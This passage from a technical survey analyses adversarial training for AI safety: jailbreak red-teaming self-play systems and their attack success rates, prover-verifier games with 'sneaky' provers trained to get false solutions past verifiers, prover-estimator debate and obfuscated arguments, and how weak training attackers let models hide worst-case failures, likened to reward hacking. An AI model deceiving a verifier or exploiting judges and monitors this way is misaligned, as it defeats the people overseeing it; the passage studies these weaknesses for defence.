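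During Self-RedTeam's training, the share of games in which the defender avoided a harmful reply levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest this means training was approaching the safe region that the theorem predicts. But their five trained models gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public benchmark, as judged by WildGuard, which also judged replies during training. The training figure measured success against the training attacker, whereas the WildJailbreak prompts came from a different source.

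Wen and colleagues tested their trained attacker on 600 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B model, compared with 37.3% for an attacker without this training. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. That 1.5-point difference could be due to chance, but the trained attacker had clearly lost its advantage.

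Both attackers had low success rates, but other tests suggest that many successful attacks were left to find. The researchers separately ran five automated attack methods against the finished MAGIC defender on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The most successful method worked on 54.7% of requests, again according to GPT-4o. The defender had learned to resist only attacks much weaker than the strongest available.

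AdvGame's attacker came closer to a best response, at least for attacks written in ordinary language. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded against its own Qwen defender on 11.3% of HarmBench requests. Two established methods that also produce readable text succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. A third method, which produces unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues deliberately leave such text outside the scope of their defence, but a real attacker can send it. When unreadable prompts are included, the training attacker's success rate was at least 14 percentage points below the worst case.

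### How far did attack success fall?

All three papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, a set of harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. The papers used different judges, so the figures in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Evaluation by | Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Paper's own later system |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 30.3% | 17.9% | – |
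| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% (MAGIC) |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% (AdvGame) |

Attack success fell in every case, and the two later systems reduced it far more than Self-RedTeam did. But the MAGIC evaluation favours MAGIC over Self-RedTeam, because Qwen3Guard judged the test and also supplied MAGIC's reward, while Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard. AdvGame's evaluation is less open to this objection because its judge, GPT-4o, was not the judge used in training.

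Wen and colleagues checked their judge by scoring the original model's replies to plain HarmBench requests, and found that Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave similar rates of 24.1% and 25.6%. Their other results suggest that this agreement doesn't carry over to trained models. On the same kind of request, the attack success rate for MAGIC's defender was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o, or 6 and 43 harmful replies out of 320.

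This doesn't necessarily mean that MAGIC learned to exploit its own judge, because Self-RedTeam's rate also differed between judges, at 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o, even though it had trained with neither. MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam according to both judges. But the theorems guarantee only that the judge approves the defender's responses, and two reasonable judges can produce rates that differ by a factor of seven for the same defender.

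Conversations of several turns were much harder to defend against. For each of 158 harmful requests, Wen and colleagues ran ten planned conversations and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 94.9% for the original Qwen2.5-7B model, 89.9% for Self-RedTeam and 85.4% for MAGIC. The share of individual conversations that succeeded fell from 50.7% for the original model to 43.0% for MAGIC. These results don't contradict MAGIC's theorem, which covers one prompt and one reply, but attackers can usually send more than one prompt.

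The theorems also don't guarantee that a model stays useful, and rewarding answers to harmless requests had mixed success in preserving usefulness. After AdvGame training, the Qwen model answered 94.4% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble attacks, down from 100%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### Should the two sides train at the same time?

The three papers disagree about how to organise training. Liu and colleagues argue that when the two sides train in separate phases, attackers specialise in weaknesses that the defender is about to lose, and defenders always lag behind. Paulus and colleagues add that alternating optimisation can be inefficient and unstable. Wen and colleagues do alternate. They object to Self-RedTeam's use of one model for both roles, which they claim inevitably makes the gradients conflict.

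Whether the attacker and defender train at the same time is a separate question from whether they share weights. AdvGame, for example, trains them concurrently with separate weights.

A small example shows how shared weights can go wrong. Let

f = ½(x − 1)² − ½(y + 1)².

The defender does best at x = 1 and the attacker at y = −1, whatever the other chooses. Now suppose a single weight θ serves as both x and y. The defender's update pushes θ by −(θ − 1) and the attacker's by −(θ + 1), for a total of −2θ. Training therefore settles at θ = 0, where the two pushes cancel. Each player could still gain by moving alone, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium and the safety theorem doesn't apply. The worst-case loss there is 1/2, compared with 0 at x = 1.

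A real network has billions of weights and receives a different instruction for each role, so it may be able to keep the roles largely separate. Wen and colleagues don't measure how much the gradients conflict in practice. Paulus and colleagues argue that even if the gradients don't conflict, a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is already unsafe to release as a defender.

The best evidence for the lag comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. According to a GPT-4o classifier, 86.3% of this attacker's prompts ended up relying on a single tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. But a fixed defender is an extreme case. In MAGIC, neither side stays fixed for more than 15 steps, so the attacker has much less time to specialise.

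The mathematics also doesn't settle whether the two sides should train in turns or concurrently. Taking turns stops the outward spiral in f = xy but can lead to endless cycling in other games. Self-RedTeam's theorem doesn't favour concurrent training, although Liu and colleagues argue that freezing either side nullifies its guarantee. The theorem describes the equilibrium, not how training reaches it, so a defender that reached the same equilibrium by taking turns would be just as safe.

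Varying only the timing would show whether it matters. The main ablations in the three papers, which remove or change one component at a time, don't do this. Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, with the same additional fine-tuning, self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 50.5% to 37.2%, as judged by WildGuard. This is evidence that training against an adaptive attacker helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because an alternating attacker also adapts.

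The variants of MAGIC remove the game, freeze the attacker, replace it with a weaker one, or make the defender write out its reasoning. None updates both models at once or makes them share weights.

AdvGame's ablations suggest that other design choices can easily hide the effect of update order. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full system's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5%. It rose to 16.6% when the attacker was not trained to attack better, and to 30.8% when the training judge scored replies singly instead of in pairs. It rose most, to 49.5%, when the current models generated the training data instead of versions whose weights were a running average over recent steps. If these details matter more than whether the attacker learns at all, comparing complete systems can't show which update order is better.

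The version of AdvGame most comparable to Self-RedTeam uses a judge that gives scores, as Self-RedTeam's does. This version had an attack success rate of 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Both train concurrently, so the difference can't come from timing. It may come from AdvGame's separate weights, its non-zero-sum payoffs, or its different training judge.

None of the three systems gives the attacker a faster learning rate. MAGIC and AdvGame each report a single learning rate, and MAGIC gives both sides equal numbers of updates. Self-RedTeam can't set separate rates because the two roles share the same weights, although it could scale up the attacker's part of the loss. The theorems about a fast follower therefore don't apply to these systems, even near an equilibrium, and the experiments don't test whether a faster attacker would have produced a safer defender.

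## Why does it matter whether the verifier or the prover moves first?

In verifier training, the prover's and verifier's interests partly overlap, whereas in red-teaming the attacker always gains when the defender fails. If a claim is true, the prover and verifier both do best when the verifier accepts it, and they conflict only when the claim is false. The game is therefore general-sum, and the order in which they commit can decide whether the verifier gets any useful information from the prover.

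Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced this game for neural networks. Each problem is a yes-or-no question. The prover sees the problem and sends one message. The verifier sees the problem and the message and gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The losses are

verifier: −log p if the answer is yes, −log(1 − p) if it is no
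prover: −log p in both cases

so the prover always argues for "yes".

The verifier has to be too weak to solve the problem alone but still able to check the prover's help. In one experiment, the verifier can process only parts of an image, so it depends on the prover to select them. On harder problems, the developer may not need to impose a limit, because a small network that can't find a solution may still be able to check one. The aim is a verifier that is both complete (every true claim can get through) and sound (no false claim can).

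### Eight orders of play

The outcome depends on when the verifier and the prover each commit to their weights and when the problem is revealed. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of these events. For each order, they check whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

| Order | Every good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is a good protocol | What goes wrong |
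|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then problem | Yes | No | The players may never coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Problem, then both players at once | No | No | The verifier memorises the answer |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier memorises the answer |
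| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier memorises the answer |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier memorises the answer |

The simplest failure is memorisation. If the verifier receives the problem before it chooses its weights, it can choose weights that always output the right answer to that one problem, without learning to check anything. A verifier that trains for a long time on a small, fixed set of problems could similarly memorise the answers.

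The other two failures are easier to see in a toy problem that Anil and colleagues call the *binary erasure channel*. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is yes if it is 1. Only the prover sees the bit. It can send the true bit or a blank, but not the wrong bit, so the message "1" proves that the answer is yes.

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first. If it always sends the true bit, the verifier learns to answer every problem correctly, and the prover's loss is infinite because p is 0 whenever the bit is 0. If it sends only blanks, the verifier can do no better than p = 1/2, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns nothing about the bit.

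The same thing happens in less artificial problems. Once the verifier has fully adapted to the prover, its average p equals the share of problems whose answer is yes, whatever the prover sends. Informative messages only spread p out around that average. Because the prover's loss, −log p, is convex, this spread raises its average loss, which gives it a reason to hide the answer. With a loss of 1 − p instead, the spread would not change its average loss, so the prover would have no reason to hide the answer or to reveal it.

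Now suppose the verifier commits first and accepts only the message "1". The prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever the bit is 1. When the bit is 0, the verifier will not accept any message the prover can send, so the verifier's loss is 0.

The general proof works the same way. It assumes that at least one complete and sound verifier is available. The leader gets a loss of 0 by committing to that verifier, because the prover's best reply to a true claim is to prove it. Any other verifier has a positive loss. If it is incomplete, there is a true claim that no message can get accepted, and if it is unsound, a best-responding prover will find a false claim that gets through. So the verifier is complete and sound at every verifier-first equilibrium, at least on problems that can occur.

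If the players commit at the same time, the good protocol is still an equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria. Suppose the prover always sends a blank and the verifier answers 1/2 whatever it receives, which gives each a loss of 0.69. Neither can reduce its loss by changing alone, because the verifier has no information to use and the prover's messages don't affect the answer.

By committing first, the verifier avoids this loss, so it profits from leading, like the first firm in von Stackelberg's market.

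### What gradient training finds

Anil and colleagues also prove two results about gradient descent on the erasure channel. The prover sends "1" with probability a when the bit is 1, and "0" with probability b when the bit is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. A small penalty of strength λ on overconfident answers keeps p away from 0 and 1.

In the simultaneous game, training reaches the good protocol from any starting point where the prover uses each available message at least some of the time. The theorem statement requires only "reasonable learning rates", but the proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that the verifier always plays its best response.

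For example, when a = b = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the verifier's best response is p = 0.92 after a "1", 0.08 after a "0" and 0.5 after a blank. If the prover treats these replies as fixed, raising a lowers its loss at a rate of 0.61, because p is higher after a "1" than after a blank. Raising b increases its loss. So a rises to 1 and b falls, and the verifier learns that a blank means no.

If the prover leads, its gradient also includes the verifier's reaction. Sending "1" more often on true claims makes a blank stronger evidence that the claim is false, which hurts the prover when it is false. At the same starting point, raising a now increases the prover's loss at a rate of 0.23. Whatever the learning rates, both a and b fall to 0, and the prover ends up sending only blanks.

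In both proofs, the verifier always plays its best response. The proofs differ only in whether the prover's gradient accounts for the verifier's reaction. As with the two firms in von Stackelberg's market, a player does not become the leader just by learning slowly. In the first theorem, the verifier learns faster, as a follower would, but training still reaches the protocol it would have chosen as leader.

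That is encouraging, but the erasure channel is an easy case because the rules prevent the prover from forging a proof. Anil and colleagues claim only local convergence for the verifier-first version of the game.

### Freezing the verifier

In their experiments, they looked for a Nash equilibrium by updating the prover and verifier in turn with ordinary gradient steps. They didn't compute the verifier-first equilibrium directly because the leader's gradient takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium of this game is also a Nash equilibrium, so a developer can find a Nash equilibrium first and then test whether it is a verifier-first one.

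On the erasure channel, the verifier received five updates for every prover update. Since the verifier is meant to be the leader, this is the reverse of the theory's recommendation that the follower learn faster. The verifier got the extra updates because they helped keep it from ignoring the prover early in training.

They also trained the prover to solve the problem before the game began, so that its first messages would carry some information. This made little difference on the erasure channel but sped up training considerably on *FindThePlus*, a harder task. Both measures help with the coordination problem, which would not arise if the verifier really led.

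In FindThePlus, each image is 10 by 10 pixels and contains one small plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The verifier took one step per round, while the prover took more steps when the verifier was doing well, up to 15. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch most likely to be mistaken for a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

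High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is sound. It may have learned to recognise a "tell", some irrelevant feature of this prover's messages that happens to differ between true and false claims. A new prover wouldn't have the same tell. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways:

1. They trained the prover for another 500 steps against the fixed verifier.
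2. They optimised the messages themselves, separately for each problem, to make the verifier accept.

These attacks correspond to the two orders of play that have only good equilibria. In the first, the prover chooses its weights before it sees the problem, and in the second, it chooses each message after seeing the problem. Both attacks are inner maximisations for the soundness part of the worst-case loss.

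| Task and attack | Recall, game | Precision, game | Recall, cooperative | Precision, cooperative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erasure channel, new prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, new prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The "cooperative" verifiers trained with a prover that always argued for the true answer. They accepted every true claim, but an adversarial prover could also get every false claim accepted. The precision figures seem to be mislabelled, because precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, which can't be 0 if the verifier accepts all the true ones. The paper's captions also use "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and the numbers make sense on that reading.

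The FindThePlus result is probably a little optimistic. Performance fluctuated throughout training, so Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best in the frozen test, from the best of four runs. They also concede that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept. Passing the test therefore shows only that these two attacks failed, although failing it would show that the verifier is unsound.

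### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the game on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover wrote out a solution, and the verifier scored how likely it was to be correct. One language model played either a *helpful* or a *sneaky* prover, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

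Their theorem states that a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. It assumes that the prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, it earns more for more convincing ones. It also assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions.

The proof doesn't require the verifier to move first. It places no limit on what the verifier can compute, so the verifier can be a perfect classifier of solutions, which has a loss of 0 against any pair of provers. A verifier that only plays a best response therefore also has a loss of 0, and the rest of the argument works for Nash equilibria too.

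Order matters again if the verifier is limited, as it was in the experiments. Suppose both provers write in a style that a small verifier can't follow, and the verifier scores every solution 1/2. The helpful prover gains nothing by writing more clearly, because the verifier would still score its solution 1/2. This is the coordination failure that Anil and colleagues describe, and the theorem avoids it by assuming a verifier that never needs the prover's help.

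Training ran in rounds:

1. Train a fresh verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a fresh prover against it with reinforcement learning, giving it each role half the time.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

Only the data carried over from one round to the next. The second step approximates the follower's best response, but the verifier learns from past provers rather than anticipating the next one.

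Keeping the old attacks can still make a large difference. In the game with loss (x − y)², a leader who always responds to the latest attack jumps between 0 and 1 forever. If the leader instead minimises the average loss over all past attacks, it chooses their mean. The next attack is 1 when the mean is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above, which pulls the mean back toward 1/2. So x converges to 1/2, the leader's best choice. This convergence isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but the example is a reason to expect training on all past attacks to work better than simple alternation.

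### Did the solutions become easier to check?

Kirchner and colleagues began by observing that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to follow. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as this training went on. Late in training, the solutions were long and largely unintelligible, though their answers were often right.

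After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the initial model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. The contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the initial model's. The main human study included 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgements.

They also report that people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, as one would expect if small verifiers are good stand-ins for people. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been learning or getting tired.

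Training worked when the verifier's pretraining used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

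To test soundness, they again froze the verifiers and trained new provers that had only the sneaky role. Finding an exploit generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was one-hundredth of the prover's size, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it was one-thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of the five rounds. These results measure how much effort an attack takes, so a developer relying on them would need a reason to think that a real attacker will put in less effort.

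The theorem doesn't cover the reward that worked best. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that closely follows the theorem's conditions, with a fixed penalty for any solution that doesn't fit the prover's role. It worked worse than a reward that put convincingness first and gave the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it fitted the role.

They think the problem was another tell, this time in the provers' writing style. Under the reward that followed the theorem, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier could then succeed by recognising which prover had written the text, without checking the mathematics. Under the other reward, the same kind of classifier could separate the two provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little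 better than chance in the last. The choice of reward mattered because training didn't reach an exact equilibrium, in which the sneaky prover would have removed this shortcut by copying the helpful one's style.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to train one model to find the answer and another to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this with a *solver*, trained only for correctness and then frozen, and a *translator* that rewrites the solver's solutions. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, while a sneaky translator is given the true answer and argues for a different one.

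Kim and Lee prove that verifier-first equilibria correspond exactly to pairs in which the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness now means that the verifier accepts the translation whenever the solver is right, so the system can be checkable even if the solver makes mistakes. Like the proof of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, this proof relies on a perfect classifier being available, so it would also work for Nash equilibria.

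Kim and Lee trained a small Llama 2 model as solver and translator, with a smaller verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and the prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%. Kirchner and colleagues had found a much smaller loss from the ordinary game, which Kim and Lee put at 60% against 80%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

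It isn't surprising that the translator matched the solver's accuracy, since it earns reward for copying the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. It remains unclear whether the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human tests. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured. They also report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, but two rounds are not much evidence of a trend.

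Their verifier also gave each round's data twice the weight of the previous round's. In the (x − y)² game, this weighting would keep x swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, with a worst-case loss of 0.44 instead of 0.25. A developer who gives more weight to recent attacks may therefore lose some of the benefit of keeping the old ones.

### When the verifier can make mistakes

Anil and colleagues' equivalence assumes a verifier that is never wrong. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that the equivalence fails if the verifier can answer at random and make some errors. In that case, a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

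The trouble comes from averaging the loss over problems. Suppose one kind of true claim makes up 99% of the data. A verifier with limited ability may minimize its average loss by getting that kind right and handling the rare kinds badly. But completeness and soundness have to hold for every claim.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use worst-case errors. Let C be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and S its highest error rate on any false one. The verifier minimises C + S, and the prover minimises C − S. They call a proof system valid if C + S is below 1, with S measured against every possible prover. The verifier can also ask questions over several rounds, which in theory lets it check a much wider class of problems than it could with a single message.

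A system is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium, but this theorem depends heavily on how "approximate" is defined. It sets the verifier's tolerance at 1 minus the lowest total error the verifier could achieve, so coming within the tolerance means little more than having a total error below 1, which is the definition of validity.

If the best possible total error were 0.1, for example, the tolerance would be 0.9. A verifier that accepted true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 55% of the time would still qualify. In complexity theory, such a weak verifier is still useful, because repeating the exchange with fresh randomness can distinguish 60% from 55% with any desired reliability. Before relying on repetition, a developer with a trained network would have to establish that the gap exists for every claim.

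They suggest two ways to reduce worst-case error. The first is to minimise the average error and show that the problem is regular enough for this to control the worst case. The second is to add an adversary that picks the hardest claims. In this three-player game, the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The game has the same approximate solutions as the original.

They also extend the theorem to two provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate while the verifier questions them. The verifier can then check each prover's answers against the other's. Because the provers share a loss, the proof treats them as a single follower that chooses a joint strategy, and soundness has to hold against every such strategy.

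In the main experiment, GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a short program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The protocols with one and two provers raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover protocol also had the fewest programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts.

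But the comparison depended on the training method. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs because it learned only from examples it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The correction improved every protocol's worst-case results, and a debate between two opposing provers then did particularly well.

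The ten attempts also used provers from the same training run, which makes this a milder test than attacking a frozen verifier with a new prover. The experiments did not use the leader-follower training methods the paper recommends, in which the prover learns faster. Hammond and Adam-Day list this as a limitation and say nobody should take the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

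### A debate in which the prover leads

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. It studies *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges a small part of the argument. Debate is meant to provide a training signal on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly.

In earlier versions, one debater broke a claim into subclaims and the other had to say which was false. A dishonest debater could divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent couldn't find the flaw, even when both sides knew there was one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it had already appeared in experiments.

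In the new protocol, the prover, Alice, still divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that one. If Alice submits a large piece of software and claims it works, Bob doesn't have to find the bug. He can give low probabilities to the parts she hasn't tested well, and if she can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, she loses.

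The game is zero-sum, and Alice leads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose this order because of how much computation each side needs. Completeness holds in either order, because an Alice who always answers correctly and argues well can beat any Bob, however powerful, so she loses nothing by committing first.

Soundness is harder to prove because the proof has to construct a Bob who beats a dishonest Alice on average without using much more computation than she does. It builds him by repeatedly playing Alice against herself until she can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth. This construction starts from a fixed Alice, so it wouldn't work if Bob had to commit first. A later Alice might also use more computation to find a claim he got wrong.

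Von Neumann's theorem implies that the game would have the same value in either order if the players could randomise freely, because their strategy sets are finite. The difficulty remains because the theorem doesn't limit how much computation a randomised Bob would need, and the protocol is meant to limit that computation.

The two kinds of soundness therefore give different guarantees. In Anil and colleagues' game, one fixed verifier withstands every prover. In prover-estimator debate, every prover has some estimator that can beat it if it is dishonest, but different provers may require different estimators. The second guarantee suits training, where Bob can keep learning as Alice changes. It would not justify freezing Bob and using him to monitor new provers, which is the use the frozen-verifier test examines.

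The right order depends on which player the guarantee has to hold for, and against whom, not on which player is called the "prover". In debate, Alice's answers have to be right, so she leads and her critic follows. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier's answers have to be right, so the verifier leads.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. If every efficient argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

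## What does a weak adversary do to the mathematics?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the follower plays its best response or comes close to it. A training attacker has a limited number of steps, a limited set of attacks and an objective that somebody had to choose, so it usually falls short. If ŷ(x) is the attack it finds against the model x, the best-response gap is

g(x) = φ(x) − f(x, ŷ(x)).

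Training therefore lowers φ(x) − g(x), the loss the developer records. The leader can reduce this loss by making the worst attack less harmful or harder to find, but only the first makes the model safer.

Hiding an attack can be very easy. Let y lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x, y) = 1 + y − x sin(2πy).

Suppose the attacker checks the slope at y = 0 and jumps to whichever end of the range is uphill. At x = 0 the slope is 1, so the attacker jumps to y = 1 and causes a loss of 2, the true worst case. At x = 0.2 the slope at y = 0 is about −0.26, so the attacker jumps to y = −1 and the recorded loss is 0. The worst-case loss at x = 0.2 is slightly higher, at 2.02, but a developer who compares the two models by recorded loss will choose x = 0.2.

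Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* for image classifiers trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step. If the network is flexible enough, the training loss has at least two very different minima. In one, no permitted perturbation does much harm. In the other, the loss curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient step is a poor guide to harmful perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designer didn't intend.

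Tramèr and colleagues address this by adding attacks computed on other, fixed models, which the model in training can't weaken. They show that a model robust to these attacks has bounded error against a future attacker who can't see its weights, if the attacker is not much stronger on average than the training attacks. But fixed attacks don't respond to the leader, so they have to be varied. In the (x − y)² game, training only against y = 0 would give x = 0 instead of the leader's best choice, 1/2.

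### A follower that goes part of the way

In the game f = −½x² + xy − ¼y², the follower's best response is y = 2x and the worst-case loss is ½x², so the robust choice is x = 0. Suppose the follower moves only a fraction θ of the way from 0 to its best response and plays y = 2θx. The resulting loss is then (1 − θ)²x² below the worst case.

If the leader treats the attack as fixed, its gradient is −x + y = (2θ − 1)x. With an exact follower, this gradient equals the slope of φ, as Danskin's theorem implies. When θ is below ½, the gradient has the wrong sign and training moves away from the robust point.

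The leader can instead differentiate through the follower's response, so that its gradient includes the effect of its own move on the attack. This gradient is the slope of the recorded loss, (−1 + 4θ − 2θ²)x, and it points the right way when θ is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

| θ | Recorded loss | Gap | Gradient, attack held fixed | Gradient through the response |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | −0.14x² | 0.64x² | −0.6x | −0.28x |
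| 0.4 | 0.14x² | 0.36x² | −0.2x | 0.28x |
| 0.6 | 0.34x² | 0.16x² | 0.2x | 0.68x |
| 1.0 | 0.50x² | 0 | x | x |

If the follower starts from y = 0 each time and takes K gradient steps of size 0.2, then θ = 1 − 0.9ᴷ. An ordinary leader needs the follower to take at least seven steps, while a leader that differentiates through the follower's response needs it to take only four.

At θ = 0.4, an ordinary leader with a learning rate of 0.1 goes from x = 0.1 to x = 0.72 in 100 steps. The recorded loss rises too, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong. At θ = 0.2, the leader goes from x = 0.1 to about 1.03 in 40 steps, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.005 to 0.53. But the recorded loss falls from about 0 to −0.15, so the training curve looks like that of a successful run.

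Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) analyze the general case of the second kind of leader in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*. They assume the attacker runs one or more known algorithms from scratch against each new x and keeps the best result. If each algorithm's output varies smoothly with x, as it does for several steps of gradient ascent on a smooth loss, the leader makes almost steady progress and can't get caught in a cycle. Within on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, it finds a point where the slope of the recorded loss, suitably smoothed, is at most ε.

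This avoids the cycling seen in gradient descent-ascent, but the leader reduces φ − g instead of φ. At θ = 0.2, steadily reducing the recorded loss moves θ away from the robust point. Differentiating through the search also adds the slope of g to the leader's gradient, which gives the leader a direct incentive to widen the gap.

### A follower with too few attacks

Suppose now that the follower does find the best attack within its limits, but training restricts it to |y| ≤ 0.5 while real attackers can use |y| ≤ 2. Let x range from −1 to 1. The recorded loss is 0 at x = 0, rises to 0.0625 at x = 0.5, and falls to −0.0625 at x = 1. The model x = 1 therefore scores better in training than the robust model, x = 0, but its true worst-case loss is 0.5, the highest in the range, reached at y = 2.

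Gradient training settles at 0 if it starts with |x| below 0.5, and otherwise goes to 1 or −1. The local theory doesn't help choose between these outcomes. The origin passes the strict local Stackelberg test in both the training game and the real one, because the follower never reaches its limit near the origin. A developer who trains several models from different starting points and keeps the one with the lowest recorded loss will probably release the worst model, and a better optimiser for the leader makes this more likely.

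However, a training attacker doesn't have to be as strong as the real one. With a limit of 0.6, x = 1 scores 0.01 and the robust point is again the best choice. With a limit of 1, gradient training reaches 0 from every starting point between −1 and 1, although real attackers have twice that range. But the developer can't tell which limit is enough without knowing something about φ beyond the training range.

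### What an accurate inner search guarantees

The simplest guarantee applies if training finds the true minimum of the recorded loss, at some model x̂. The recorded loss there can't exceed that of the safest model, which in turn can't exceed the smallest value of φ. Adding back the gap gives

φ(x̂) ≤ min φ + g(x̂).

If the follower always comes within δ of the maximum, weak training therefore raises the worst-case loss by at most δ. In the example with the limit of 0.5, the bound g(1) is 0.5625, and the actual increase is 0.5.

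*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient training can reach a bound of this form. If the network is wide enough, the recorded loss at some point in the run is at most ε above the smallest φ available near the initial weights. The theorem holds for any attack algorithm, even one that leaves every image unchanged, so it can't by itself show that a network is robust. The developer still has to add g to get the worst-case loss. The proof also requires a network width that grows as 1/ε⁷.

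Gao and colleagues note that their analysis extends to training with verification methods, which compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for an attack. An inaccurate bound makes the model look less safe than it is.

For losses that are not convex in the weights, Jin and colleagues give a guarantee in terms of the slope of φ. Because φ can have kinks, they first smooth it. Let ℓ be the maximum rate at which the gradient of f can change, and define

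φₛ(x) = min over x′ of [φ(x′) + ℓ‖x′ − x‖²].

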